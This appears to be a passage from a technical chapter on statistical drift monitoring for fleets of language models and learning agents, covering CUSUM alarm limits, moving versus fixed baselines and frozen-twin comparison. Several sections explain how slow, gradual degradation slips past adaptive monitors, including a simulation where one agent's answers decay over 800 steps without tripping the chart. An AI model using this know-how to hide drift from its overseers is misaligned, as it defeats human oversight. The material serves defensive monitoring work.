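Each increase of 1 in the limit makes false alarms nearly three times as rare and delays detection by two days. A *Shewhart chart* raises an alarm when a single result is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it gives a false alarm every 370 days on average but takes 44 days to detect the same shift. It detects large shifts slightly faster than a CUSUM chart with a limit of 5, taking an average of 2.0 days instead of 2.6 for a shift of three standard deviations. The chapter notes that people often use both charts together.

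With 12 strata, the operator has 12 charts that can give false alarms. At a limit of 5, a healthy fleet would produce a false alarm about every 39 days. Raising the limit to 6 would extend the interval to about 106 days.

These figures also hold only if the operator knows the true baseline. If the baseline is half a standard deviation too high, a healthy stratum will appear to have declined, and a chart with a limit of 5 will give a false alarm after 38 days on average instead of 465. A baseline estimated from one day's 200 probes will be off by at least half a standard deviation, in either direction, about 62% of the time. With 20 days of probes, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

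An operator with many charts can also combine them. *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series* (Watson, Septier and colleagues, 2021) simulated ten sensors and compared two rules with equally rare false alarms. A rule based on the largest CUSUM total detected a change sooner when it affected one or two sensors, but adding up all the totals was faster when it affected three or more.

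As in the example with 12 strata, the better rule depends on how widely the fault has spread, which the operator doesn't know beforehand. Watson and colleagues suggest a compromise that combines only the totals above a certain fraction of the largest one. In the method from *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012), the operator instead assumes what fraction of the data streams will change, but not which ones.

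### Why a moving baseline can hide drift

A fixed baseline becomes outdated when the operator installs a better model or users start asking different questions. Updating the baseline regularly prevents alarms about such changes, but it can hide a slow decline.

Suppose a stratum's pass rate starts at 80% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. An operator who sends 200 probes a day and compares each week with the one before should expect a fall of 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. The expected z stays at about 0.5 because each week's baseline has fallen almost as much as the results. After 90 days the pass rate is down to 71%, and a comparison with the original week gives a z of about 5.6.

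*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) allows operators to compare a language model's behavior with either the previous period or the original baseline. Using both is safer. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, uses a moving reference to allow for slow, harmless drift and a fixed one that eventually detects attacks that grow too slowly for the moving reference to catch. A fixed reference can also need fewer resources, as *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) found when it tested for drift in data from the online retailer Trendyol.

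The adaptive monitors in the hospital simulation updated their reference only when they had detected no drift. This keeps obvious faults out of the reference, but a slow decline whose steps are each too small to detect can still enter it. The simulation inserted only abrupt changes, so it did not test this weakness.

### Monitoring many agents

Choosing a baseline is harder for AI agents that learn while they work, because their behaviour is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation in which five agents asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never updated what they knew soon got only about 20% of those ten questions right, no better than guessing.

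The researchers used a chart with alarm limits to monitor how similar the group's answers were over time. With fixed limits, the chart repeatedly raised alarms because the agents were learning. Recalculating the limits from the last 200 steps removed most of these alarms. The researchers then made one agent gradually replace its answers with a useless phrase. The chart clearly detected the change when it took ten steps. When the change took 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the group's behaviour, so the behaviour mostly stayed within them. The other agents' accuracy declined slowly and settled at a lower level.

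Helm and colleagues conjecture that any monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow harm. Their accuracy results suggest a possible way around it, which is to set a fixed minimum for accuracy. The chart measured how much the answers had changed, regardless of whether they were right. An accuracy minimum would allow learning that keeps answers correct and still reveal a slow decline. It requires an up-to-date answer key, which is easy to get for questions about the weather but much harder for open-ended work.

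In another simulation, *Recursive Governance* (2026) gave each of 17 agents its own drift threshold. The monitor flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the ten healthy ones. This was an easy test because the drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold. Three of the healthy agents would also have triggered a mild alarm if the thresholds had been set using a different method of estimating normal variation.

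*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring this variation by running an agent repeatedly on the same task, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. The paper also discusses keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests. The operator periodically gives the twin a sample of the live system's inputs and compares their answers. If users start asking harder questions, both systems receive them, so a difference in the answers is more likely to come from what the live system has accumulated since the tests.

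A frozen twin would be useful for coding agents whose memories grow from session to session. But the operator has to run an extra copy and process users' inputs twice. The twin's knowledge also becomes outdated, so a difference may mean that the live agent has improved. Richard and colleagues describe the idea without testing it. The twin also shares a weakness with any single sentinel, because a twin on one type of server has only that server's hardware faults.

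### Following up an alarm

A statistical alarm only shows that something has changed. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of machine-learning monitoring and found that most methods monitor only a model's inputs and outputs. They note that many changes are harmless, that some failures cause no detectable change, and that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when nobody has defined what is normal for the system. They recommend combining the statistics with information about the surrounding system.

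For a fleet of language models, this information would include a log of new builds, prompt changes, hardware replacements and load-balancing changes in each stratum. If pass rates fall in one stratum, the operator can look for changes that reached it shortly before the drop. Such a log might have helped Anthropic find its misrouting sooner.

An operator that makes ten changes a day will find some change before every alarm, including the false ones. To test a suspected change, the operator can reverse it for a random half of the affected stratum. If the pass rate recovers only in that half, the change was probably the cause. If neither half recovers, the operator should look for another cause. If both recover, the fault was temporary or the alarm was false.
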